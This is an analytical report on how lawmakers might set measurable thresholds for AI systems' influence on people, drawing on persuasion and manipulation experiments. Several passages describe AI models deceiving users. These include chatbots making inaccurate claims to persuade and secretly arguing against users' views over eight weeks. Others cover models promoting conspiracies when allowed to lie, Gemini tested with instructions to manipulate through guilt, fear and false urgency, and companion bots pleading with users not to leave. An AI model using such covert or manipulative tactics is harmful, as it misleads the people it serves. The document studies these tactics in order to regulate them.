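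An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. The researchers set a lower and an upper limit, say −0.3 and 0.3 standard deviations, and run a separate test against each. They can do this by calculating a 90% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, and checking that all of it lies between the limits. An interval from −0.1 to 0.2 would pass, but one from −0.2 to 0.5 would be inconclusive, since the true effect might be zero or substantial.

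Lakens illustrates the method with a finding that people who had just seen organic food judged others' moral failings more harshly. When other researchers repeated the experiment with 184 people, the two groups differed by 0.03 points on a seven-point scale. The equivalence test showed that any effect in this experiment was probably no larger than 0.384 points, but not that organic food has no effect on moral judgement.

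The choice of test for an influence threshold changes a company's incentives. If a company passes whenever its trial finds no significant harm, it has a reason to run a small trial. Under an equivalence test, a small trial produces a wide confidence interval that will not fit between the limits, so the company must study enough people to show that any harm is minor.

Choosing the limits is hard. Lakens would prefer researchers to derive them from theory or from costs and benefits, but most psychological theories do not specify which effects are too small to count. He suggests that researchers without a better basis use the smallest effect they have the resources to study. With 100 people in each group, that is about 0.4 standard deviations. This advice suits a psychologist with a limited budget, but in regulation it would let a company's research budget determine the legal limit.

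Researchers also resort to round numbers. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, which covers 43 countries, used a d of 0.10 because the researchers could not identify any clear basis for a cut-off. A committee might choose a better threshold. Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2026) gave 57 memory researchers materials to help them decide on a smallest effect of interest in their field, and most were able to choose one. Riesthuis and colleagues propose making such decisions by consensus. For emotional dependence, experts could explain what an effect of a given size does to people, but they have no special authority on how much dependence the public should accept.

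In drug development, regulators often set the limits, for example by treating differences of up to 20% as clinically unimportant. Lakens thinks such general rules are unlikely to emerge in psychology and might be undesirable, since some people may have good reason to care about a smaller effect. Legislators cannot leave the question open, because companies need to know the limit before they run the trial.

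### Asking the people who changed

Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether a treatment helps enough. They use the minimal clinically important difference as the cut-off, which is the smallest change in a score that patients consider worthwhile. For example, *Making 'null effects' informative* gives 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale of back pain, because patients begin to say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal" at that point.

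*Minimal clinically important difference on the Beck Depression Inventory* (Button, Kounali and colleagues, 2015) used data from three trials with 1,039 patients to find such a cut-off for depression. The patients repeatedly filled in a questionnaire scored from 0 to 63 and said whether they felt better, worse or about the same since the last visit. The cut-off was the drop in score that best separated the patients who felt better from the rest. It was about 17.5% of the patient's earlier score, but 32% in the trial of patients whose depression had persisted despite antidepressants.

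Before Button and colleagues' study, an influential guideline from NICE, the body that advises England's health service on treatments, had set the cut-off for a meaningful improvement in depression at 3 points, or 2 for depression that resists treatment. Button and colleagues note that neither number had empirical support. A drop of 3 points may matter to someone who starts at 14 but hardly to someone who starts at 60. Patients with persistent depression also needed a larger improvement than others, although NICE had assumed a smaller one. A threshold for AI influence set at a fixed number of points could repeat this mistake.

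Patients' answers give a threshold a basis that round numbers lack, but most of this research concerns improvement, whereas an influence threshold mainly concerns harm. Button and colleagues found that patients who felt worse had scores about 14% to 18% higher on average, while those who felt better had scores 36% to 45% lower. People may therefore notice smaller changes for the worse than for the better. The evidence is weak because few patients got worse and the two changes were much more similar in points than in percentages.

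In *Validity of the Anchor in Estimating the Smallest Subjectively Experienced Difference*, Anvari (2023) asked 903 people about their mood on two consecutive days. Among those who felt "a little less positive" on the second day, ratings had dropped by about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, while among those who felt "a little more positive," they had risen by less than 0.2. Memory is part of the problem, because people's reports of change seem to depend more on how they feel now than on how they felt before. Anvari warns other researchers not to use his estimates as cut-offs yet.

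The method is also weak for detecting influence, because users may misjudge how they have changed. Someone who has gradually stopped seeing friends may sincerely say that nothing has changed, and a person whom a chatbot has deceived may be pleased with their new opinion. A threshold that counted only changes users notice would miss the most skilful manipulation. Relatives' reports or records of what people did could provide a better standard, but *Decay of Impact after Self-Management Education for People with Chronic Illnesses* notes that good outside standards are rare. Its main cut-off is half a standard deviation, a common rule of thumb that does not depend on anyone's opinion of whether the change matters.

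A cut-off for individuals can also mislead when applied to averages. Hudgens and colleagues derived their 8-point cut-off after the Rejoyn trial, from its data, and then noted that the average improvement exceeded it in the Rejoyn group but not in the sham group, although the groups were only 1.5 points apart. Both groups would have passed a 7-point cut-off, and neither would have passed the 10-point cut-off that they derived from patients' own ratings of their symptoms.

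### Two systems with ten million users

Suppose two AI systems have ten million users each, and the users' distress follows a normal distribution. System A raises every user's distress by 0.05 standard deviations. System B raises the distress of one user in a thousand by two standard deviations and has no effect on anyone else. If the smallest average effect that counts is 0.2 standard deviations, neither system's effect counts, because System A's average effect is 0.05 and System B's is 0.002.

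If the cut-off for serious distress is two standard deviations above the average before anyone used either system, about 2.28% of people were already beyond it. System A raises this to 2.56%, or about 28,000 more people. System B makes 10,000 people much more distressed. If they were otherwise typical users, about 4,800 of them newly pass the cut-off, and most of the others end up a little below it.

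| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Users whose distress rises | 10 million | 10,000 |
| Rise for each of them, in standard deviations | 0.05 | 2 |
| Average rise across all users | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Additional people past the cut-off | About 28,000 | About 4,800 |

System A looks worse on both the average and the number of people past the cut-off, but each of those 28,000 people was already very close to it and changed no more than System A's other users. Probably none of them would notice, whereas System B's 10,000 users certainly would, and some might end up in hospital.

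The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose gave the classic argument for taking System A seriously. *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 2001, reprinted from 1985) contrasts protecting the people at highest risk with reducing the causes of disease across a whole population. A small risk to many people can produce more cases than a large risk to a few. In Rose's data, mothers under 30 each had a very low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, but they had half of all such babies because they were so numerous. A later analysis of 52 populations, *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals* (1990), found that averages for blood pressure, weight, alcohol and salt were correlated with the number of people at the extremes. This supports the arithmetic for System A, though populations differ in many ways at once and distress may not behave like blood pressure.

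Stephen John's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* argues that we have ethical reasons both to help those at greatest risk and to improve the health of the population as a whole, and that these reasons can conflict. A regulator of AI systems can act on both by setting one limit on the average change and another on the number of people who become much worse. System A might break the first limit and System B the second.

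The second limit is harder to enforce. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a system, so the main sign of System B's effect in a trial would be a slightly larger share of very distressed people, 2.32% instead of 2.28%. Detecting that difference would take an enormous number of participants. It would be much easier if researchers knew in advance which users were vulnerable.

### Benefits, duration and the comparison

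Suppose that System B also makes all its other users slightly happier, by 0.01 standard deviations. Average distress now falls, so a threshold based on the net effect would classify System B as beneficial, even though the 10,000 would be no better off. It seems fairer to count harms separately when deciding whether a system should have special duties, and to consider its benefits when choosing those duties. A therapy app that helps most patients and harms a few might then need warnings and closer monitoring, but could stay on the market.

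Small effects can also grow or disappear. If System A added another 0.05 standard deviations every month, the total after a year would be 0.6, and about 580,000 more people would have passed the cut-off. If users got used to the system, the effect might fall to zero. A test after the first month would give the same result in both cases.

Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, in *Not all effects are indispensable*, give reasons why a small effect might grow or fade. An effect can build up through repetition or spread between people. In an experiment with 61 million Facebook users, messages about voting influenced both the people who received them and their close friends. But people also get used to things, resist attempts to change them, and tend to return to their usual mood after good or bad events. Anvari and colleagues wrote partly because psychologists had begun to defend almost any small effect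 as potentially important. Of 48 works that cited a well-known article in favour of small effects, 31 used it to argue that some effect was important, and none considered arguments against. *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* also disputes the general claim that small effects become meaningful at scale and over time. Multiplying a tiny effect by a billion users is therefore only a first estimate, and a threshold should require more than one measurement.

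Every effect size also depends on what researchers compare the system with. Comparing how people feel before and after using it can mislead, because people often seek help when they feel worst and then improve anyway. In two of the trials that Button and colleagues studied, patients who said at the first follow-up that they felt "the same" had still improved by 6.4 points on average. If lonely people download an AI companion in a bad week, researchers who only compare how they felt before and after could credit the app with a recovery that it had no effect on or even slowed.

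Comparing people who use a system with people who don't comes closest to measuring its whole effect, but this is difficult if nearly everyone uses it. Rose observed that when everyone in a population has the same exposure, comparing the sick with the healthy shows only who is more susceptible. If every teenager in a town used the same recommender, comparing the anxious ones with the others would show little about whether the recommender had made the town more anxious.

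Companies usually find it easiest to compare a new version with the previous one, since they can assign each version to some users at random. This comparison works well for testing a single feature but poorly as the basis for a legal threshold. If the limit were 0.05 standard deviations per update, a company could release ten updates that each added 0.04, for a total effect of 0.4, without breaking the rule. A regulator could prevent this by requiring companies to keep an old version as a fixed comparison, at least for testing.

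A human alternative is sometimes the most useful comparison. A patient choosing between a therapy chatbot and a therapist wants to know which would help more, but a patient who has been on a waiting list for six months needs a comparison with waiting. Hudgens and colleagues mention that their sham app may have led patients to expect a benefit, making Rejoyn's measured effect smaller than it would have been against a waiting list. Companies that want to show a benefit will prefer the waiting list, while a company that wants to show little harm might compare its AI companion with another absorbing app instead of with no app. Because of these incentives, the regulator should choose the comparison.

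### Counting users, hours and features

Because effects are hard to measure, legislators may prefer a simpler trigger, such as the number of users (which China uses), a limit on hours of use or a list of design features. These are easy to check, but they measure people's exposure to a system rather than its effects. A user count would not distinguish Systems A and B from a harmless spelling checker that also has ten million users.

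Exposure limits work well for some poisons. When OEHHA, California's environmental health agency, assesses lead at school sites, it treats exposure as significant if it raises the lead in a child's blood by more than 1 microgram per decilitre, because it estimates that this would lower the child's IQ by up to one point. An IQ point is about 0.07 standard deviations, which is a third of a conventionally "small" effect and not much more than System A's. The agency doesn't have to test each child's intelligence, because other research has linked the amount of lead to the harm.

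No such link exists for hours spent with a chatbot. Scholars writing for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2025) told the Food and Drug Administration that research was still needed to determine what level of engagement with a chatbot is appropriate. Lead also has no benefits to weigh against its harm, so California can be strict about very small effects.

Who bears the burden of proof can matter in court. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on a stricter workplace limit for benzene, a chemical that causes cancer. The lead opinion held that the regulator first had to show that long-term exposure to the existing level of 10 parts per million more likely than not posed a significant risk to health. The regulator could not require the industry to prove that some level was safe. The ruling interpreted one statute, and a law on AI could place the burden on companies instead,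 but legislators who want that would be wise to say so in the law.

Hours of use are more informative when they come from a randomised trial. If users in the trial who have autoplay watch 40 minutes more a day than those who don't, autoplay has changed their behaviour, so the 40 minutes are an effect as well as an exposure. Companies that optimise for engagement often have such figures already. The extra time doesn't show whether anyone lost sleep or wished they had stopped.

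Scholars at Stanford HAI want developers of mental health chatbots to avoid features that encourage one-sided emotional relationships, but they concede that there isn't yet definitive evidence for choosing the remedies. Acting without that evidence can be reasonable when a feature does little for users and removing it has few downsides, as with a companion chatbot that pleads with users not to leave. It is harder to justify for memory, which many people find useful.

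Simple triggers work better for deciding which companies must measure their products' effects than for deciding which have done harm. A law could require a company to run a trial once its product reached a million users, or earlier if users typically spent several hours a day on it. Expensive duties could be reserved for products whose trials showed large effects, so a company with a harmless product would pay only for the trial. The law could also let the regulator order a trial after complaints, to catch small companion apps with devoted users.

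## Measuring persuasion

A law that orders a company to run a trial has to specify what kind of trial. Researchers already have a standard design for persuasion trials and have used it with around 100,000 people since 2024. They ask people for an opinion, have a chatbot argue with some of them, and ask again.

### How a persuasion trial works

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes typical persuasion experiments. Each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on three scales from 0 to 100, which the researchers averaged. Software then randomly assigned the participant to either a partner who argued for the proposal or a chatbot that talked about something unpolitical. The persuasive conversations ran for two to ten exchanges and usually took about 14 minutes. Afterwards, each participant rated the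 proposal again.

The unpolitical chat shows how much ratings change when people simply talk to a chatbot and answer the same question twice. So the estimate is:

effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating after the unpolitical chat

If both groups start at 50, and one ends at 63 and the other at 51, the effect is 12 points rather than 13.

Random assignment makes this comparison fair even without the first rating. But someone who starts at 80 tends to end near 80, and such differences between people make the averages less certain. Researchers therefore use a statistical model that in effect compares people who started from similar ratings. The model also accounts for repeated conversations with the same debater, since twenty conversations with one debater are weaker evidence about debaters in general than one conversation with each of twenty.

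Researchers usually report the effect in percentage points, which can be misread as percentages of people. A 12-point effect could mean that everyone moved 12 points along the scale, or that a few people moved a long way. Hackenburg and colleagues also counted how many people changed sides. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI model ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to various groups of humans.

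Participants who quit partway can distort the comparison. If a chatbot irritates some people so much that they leave before the second rating, its average effect will look larger than it is. Only 3.5% to 5% of participants in these experiments left after being assigned a partner, but the rate differed between groups in two of the four. The researchers calculated how much this could have affected the results and found that dropout could not explain the AI models' lead over humans.

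Earlier research found that people's judgements of how persuasive a message seems rarely correlate with how far it changes anyone's mind, though collecting them is cheaper than measuring the change itself. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) criticises OpenAI for basing a risk rating for its o1 model mainly on such judgements.

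### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest of these studies and tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. A conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. Post-training, the stage that follows this initial training, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, equal in size but with different post-training, were 3.5 points apart, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

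The researchers also did their own post-training, using 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change the participant's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This increased the persuasive effect of open models, which anyone can download and modify, by 2.3 points on average. A model small enough to run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with one of the GPT-4o versions. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

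Models told to use facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Techniques that psychologists had recommended for human persuaders, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average and never more than one. The models had a participant's opening opinion and reasons and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and political leaning. The result is reassuring about political messages tailored to a voter's age and party, but less so about AI companions, which may have months of a user's personal disclosures to draw on.

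Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to the number of factual claims a model made. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Fact-checking software rated 81% of claims across the whole study as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the model was instructed to use facts and 78% when it was given other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

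The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

### AI models against debaters and fundraisers

An effect of 10 points is hard to judge without knowing how large an effect a person could have. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with several groups of people, who all typed their messages. The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary members of the public, 6.9 for professional canvassers, 7.2 for the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 8.3 for elite debaters, including four world champions.

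The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They reached 9.7 points, still about 4 points behind the AI.

When the researchers limited the AI's replies to about the length and speed of a debater's, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. Normally it wrote 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. So the models' advantage seems to come more from the volume of argument than from any special insight into people. The contest also favored the models because the humans could not paste in prepared text or begin typing before their turn. The humans were also trying to persuade strangers, whereas a friend or a doctor might do better.

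### Opinions and actions

Opinions are easy to collect, but many of the laws described earlier are about behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, conversations raised the share of participants who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

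The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most petition signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Arguing from facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. With so few combinations to compare, the study could have missed a moderate correlation, but a second experiment gave a similar result. The effects may have differed because opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

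A threshold based on opinion change could therefore rank two chatbots in the wrong order if legislators care about what people do. It could also miss a system that changes nobody's mind but gets millions of sympathisers to act.

In their comparison of AI with professional canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how much of a £1 bonus participants would donate to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and an AI model increased it by 21 pence. This time the model had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, a strategy chosen to prompt action. The sums were tiny, and nobody knows whether the AI would also outperform canvassers when asking for a monthly pledge or a vote.

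### How long the effect lasts

The best-known evidence that a chatbot can lastingly change people's beliefs comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The model GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20%, and it was no higher two months later.

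In June 2026 *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which warned readers that the study had screened participants inconsistently and that a programming error had added stray rows to its data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and both the 20% drop and its persistence remained. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

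Changes in political opinion have proved less durable. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again asked participants from the contests with debaters and canvassers for their opinions, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months.

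| Study | Subject | Time since conversation | Share of the initial effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British policy | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Chen and colleagues | Immigration | 5 weeks | About 57% |
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | British policy | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The rows differ in subject, model and participants, so together they do not show how a single effect fades over time. Belief in conspiracies may have stayed lower because the model had addressed each person's own reasons and little in daily life revived the belief, whereas people keep hearing new arguments about immigration and taxes. Whatever the explanation, the 2026 models would have exceeded a 5-point limit on the day of the conversation but fallen within it ten months later.

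### Persuasion in ordinary use

People in these trials are paid to talk about politics. They can usually leave after two exchanges, and most stay longer, but few would start such a conversation at home. Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and point out that most experiments measure only the second. In their own experiments, with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos from political campaigns. They estimated that persuading a voter by chatbot would cost a campaign $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people to talk to it, compared with $100 by conventional means. They also estimated that chatbots would be much harder to use on a large scale.

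Chatbots have since become better at persuading the people who talk to them, though this doesn't make people more likely to start a conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven newer models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured persuasion with and without a captive audience. They built a chatbot service with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After giving people four weeks to get used to the service, they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version with secret instructions to argue against their existing view on universal basic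 income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The chatbot was supposed to argue briefly, at most once in a conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary version, and at the end 632 of these people had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The researchers asked three questions about basic income, each with a five-point answer, and combined the answers into one scale. Eight weeks of covert argument moved people by 0.034 standard deviations (0.05 points on the five-point scale), while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36 (0.49 points). The researchers also treated one of the questions, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a referendum. The covert argument would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

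The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect runs from almost zero to 0.069 standard deviations. The result is statistically significant in the researchers' planned one-sided test, which detects only movement in the direction of the argument, but borderline in a two-sided test. For the imagined referendum, the interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, which alone wouldn't show that the covert version had any effect. The interval for the open conversation runs from 16.9 to 24.9 points. The trial is therefore better evidence that the covert effect was small than that it existed. If the researchers had set the smallest effect of interest at 0.1 standard deviations, they could have ruled out an effect that large.

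### Why the two results differ

The obvious explanation is that most people rarely encountered the covert arguments. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then gave users in every group an economic news story and suggested conversation topics, which raised the share to 60%. Even so, the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

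But this explains only part of the gap. With the instructions, the share of people who encountered at least one argument against their view rose by 51 percentage points. If the effect occurred only in those people, dividing the average effect by 0.51 gives an estimate of its size, about 0.07 standard deviations. That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings for the subject received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with few openings, but their views did not change any more than the others' did.

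The arguments were also much shorter in the covert conversations, where the sentences that named basic income typically came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open ones. Chatbots seem to persuade by the volume of their claims, so a passing remark may have little effect. The two models behind the service were more persuasive in a separate test where participants had to discuss basic income, shifting their views by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations.

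Timing probably matters as well. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the covert arguments were weeks old. Among people whose chats had offered an opening to bring up basic income in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure, though these people may differ in other ways. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small, so we don't know how much of the 21 points would have lasted. If the open conversation's effect had faded as fast as the effects in the 2025 British study, it would have been around 0.14 standard deviations after a month, about four times the covert effect rather than ten times.

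A determined company could argue more forcefully or train a model specifically to persuade, but it would risk detection. Even this restrained version seemed slightly more biased to users than the ordinary one, and they were slightly less willing to keep using it. They also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasion, which could have made them more wary. Researchers can avoid this by not telling people, as a University of Zurich team did with Reddit users, but then people can't refuse to take part.

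Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy. This seems right for elections at present. They cite figures from Anthropic showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with its Claude models in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. But this does not justify the same conclusion about every subject. An AI companion that someone talks to at length about their marriage every evening has repeated opportunities to influence how they see the marriage.

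### Why a high score does not show harm

A chatbot may score as well in a persuasion trial for talking people into a false belief as for talking them out of one with good evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Models that were allowed to lie changed average belief substantially in both directions. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative, and trusted AI more afterwards.

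People in the contests with debaters and canvassers were no better at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether they felt their partner had lied. A regulator therefore can't rely on participants to report being misled, and has to check the claims.

When Costello and colleagues told the models to use only accurate information, the models became far less effective at promoting conspiracies. This suggests that measuring persuasion separately for true and false claims would be more useful than a single score. A company could have its chatbot argue for both kinds of claim and report how far it moved people in each case. A system that persuades people of true claims but not false ones is roughly what we would want from a teacher. Researchers would have to correct any false beliefs the test created, which seems feasible because corrections reversed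 the effect in this study. Pressure requires a different measurement, because a chatbot can pressure people without stating anything false.

### What a trial could add to a threshold

Persuasion trials work well for comparing versions of a product. With about 1,000 conversations in each group of human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues could estimate differences to within about 1.5 points. That is precise enough to detect an increase like the one between the two versions of GPT-4o, and a company could run such a trial before release. If the law specified the issues, the instructions and the control conversation, a rise of several points would be a reasonable trigger for further duties, such as checking the model's accuracy.

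It is less good at predicting what a product will do to its users. For that, the company also needs to know how often people have such conversations and how long the effects last:

average effect ≈ share of users who have a persuasive conversation × effect on each of them × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose one user in 50 has a persuasive conversation on some issue, the conversation shifts their opinion by 12 points, and 40% of the effect remains after a month. The average shift across all users is then about 0.1 points. If every user has such a conversation, the average is 4.8 points. Usage records can show what share of users have one, but only after release. The estimate is also rough, because covert arguments had less effect per person in ordinary use than one would expect from the laboratory figure, and nobody has established whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

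In all of these trials, researchers told the model to persuade, so the results show its ability to persuade rather than its propensity to do so. An ordinary chatbot may still influence people through what it emphasises or leaves out. Velez and colleagues could not measure this because their control group also used an ordinary chatbot. A trial of that influence would need a control group with no chatbot and would have to look for changes across many subjects, since nobody would know in advance which way people's views would shift.

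The participants were also all adults, while many of the new laws on chatbots protect only minors.

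## Measuring manipulation

A persuasion trial measures how much people change, but manipulation depends on how the change comes about. Suppose two chatbots each get a tenth of their users to move savings into a risky fund, one by explaining the fund's fees and past losses, the other by telling users that their friends are getting rich without them. Both get the same score in a persuasion trial, so to tell them apart, a tester needs a criterion for manipulation and a way to observe whether a system meets it.

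### Four criteria

Some philosophers regard manipulation as hidden influence, where people don't know that someone is trying to change their mind, or don't know how. A tester could check for this by telling half the participants what the model is trying to do. If the effect is smaller in that half, it depended on people not knowing. Under this criterion, the chatbot in the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues manipulated people even when its arguments were sound, because its instructions to make those arguments were secret. But most people would also call a companion chatbot manipulative if it begged a user not to leave, even though it hides very little.

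Akbulut and colleagues look instead at whether the influence bypasses a person's reasoning. They define rational persuasion as persuasion in which evidence changes someone's mind only if it withstands that person's own scrutiny. A tester can't observe this scrutiny directly, but can check whether the quality of the reasons affects how often people are persuaded, by having a model argue for a good option in some conversations and a bad one in others. If the model succeeds equally often with both, its methods are probably not helping people to judge. Costello and colleagues came close to such a test in their experiments with true and false claims. Counting tactics that usually bypass reasoning, such as false deadlines, is easier, but the result depends on who chose the tactics to count.

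If manipulation means exploiting a weakness, testers need to know which weaknesses a user has. Researchers could measure loneliness or money troubles beforehand, then check whether a tactic works mainly on people with these problems and whether the model uses the tactic more after a user mentions them. This criterion resembles Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act. But a larger effect on vulnerable people doesn't prove exploitation, since a lonely person may also benefit more than others from honest advice to join a choir.

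The last criterion is the manipulator's intent, which is hard to establish for a language model. The philosopher Michael Klenk, whom Akbulut and colleagues cite, describes manipulation as "sometimes hidden, always careless", a definition that doesn't require intent. A careless influencer uses whatever works, whether or not it gives people good reasons. To judge whether a company is careless, a tester could look at the system's instructions, its training goals and the experiments behind each feature. If the company tested its messages only for how long they kept people in the app, it was careless in Klenk's sense, even if no employee meant to manipulate anyone. Outsiders rarely see such records. They can see how a company earns its money, but that is weak evidence of carelessness, because companies also keep customers by making good products.

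Definitions of manipulation vary even within one company. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's public summary of the research by Akbulut and colleagues, describes manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices. A tester using that definition would have to show that the choice was bad for the person, whereas Akbulut and colleagues also count attempts that fail.

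### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues counted a model's tactics and also measured whether people changed. In the experiments described earlier, participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after reading flip cards or having at least five exchanges with one of the two versions of Gemini 3 Pro. Both the cards and the model favoured one side.

Participants answered policy questions from their own country, such as whether India should replace farm subsidies with cash payments. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two food supplements, one stronger and the other safer.

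The researchers turned the ratings into yes-or-no outcomes. A participant who was neutral or already leaned the model's way counted as having a strengthened view after moving at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, such as from 60 to 80. A participant who leaned the other way counted as switching sides after crossing the midpoint. A small move across the midpoint, such as from 49 to 51, could therefore count when a larger move from 60 to 75 did not.

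Participants could also act on their views, for example by investing a small bonus or giving it up for a trial supply of a supplement. The funds, supplements and charities were fictitious, and the researchers debriefed everyone. The following percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| Outcome | Flip cards | Model told to persuade | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
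| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
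| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: gave up bonus for supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effect relative to the flip cards in finance. There, the odds that participants strengthened a view were 4.76 times as high with the manipulative version as with the cards, although the share who did so was slightly less than three times as high. But this comparison reflects every difference between a conversation and a few cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may simply have engaged more deeply with the technical details by talking about them.

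Comparing the two versions of the model comes closer to isolating manipulation. They did not differ significantly on nine of the twelve outcomes, where the gap was at most four percentage points. The exceptions were strengthened views in finance and both measures of belief in health. The instructions to manipulate made the most difference in health, where they raised the share who switched sides from 41% to 55%. King notes that the model was least effective in health, which is true when it is compared with the flip cards.

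Even this comparison is imperfect. The other version was instructed not to deceive people, so some of the gap may come from false claims rather than emotional pressure. That version also did badly on health topics, for reasons that may have little to do with manipulation. Participants rated its knowledge 2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the manipulative version, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's safety training in this area made its conversations less engaging.

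### Counting the tactics

To measure propensity, the study used a second language model to check every reply in the policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user, and casting doubt on the user's own perception.

The main evidence that propensity does not consistently predict efficacy is that the two versions changed policy views about equally, although one used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies and the other in 8.8%. The researchers did not count tactics in finance or health because they had checked the judging model only on policy conversations. We therefore don't know whether the number of tactics would have predicted the outcome in those two domains, where the instructions to manipulate made a difference.

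Beliefs changed more often in conversations where the model maligned an out-group or cast doubt on the user's surroundings, but not in those where it appealed to fear or guilt. No tactic was significantly associated with what people did. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting. If so, such appeals may work better than the figures suggest.

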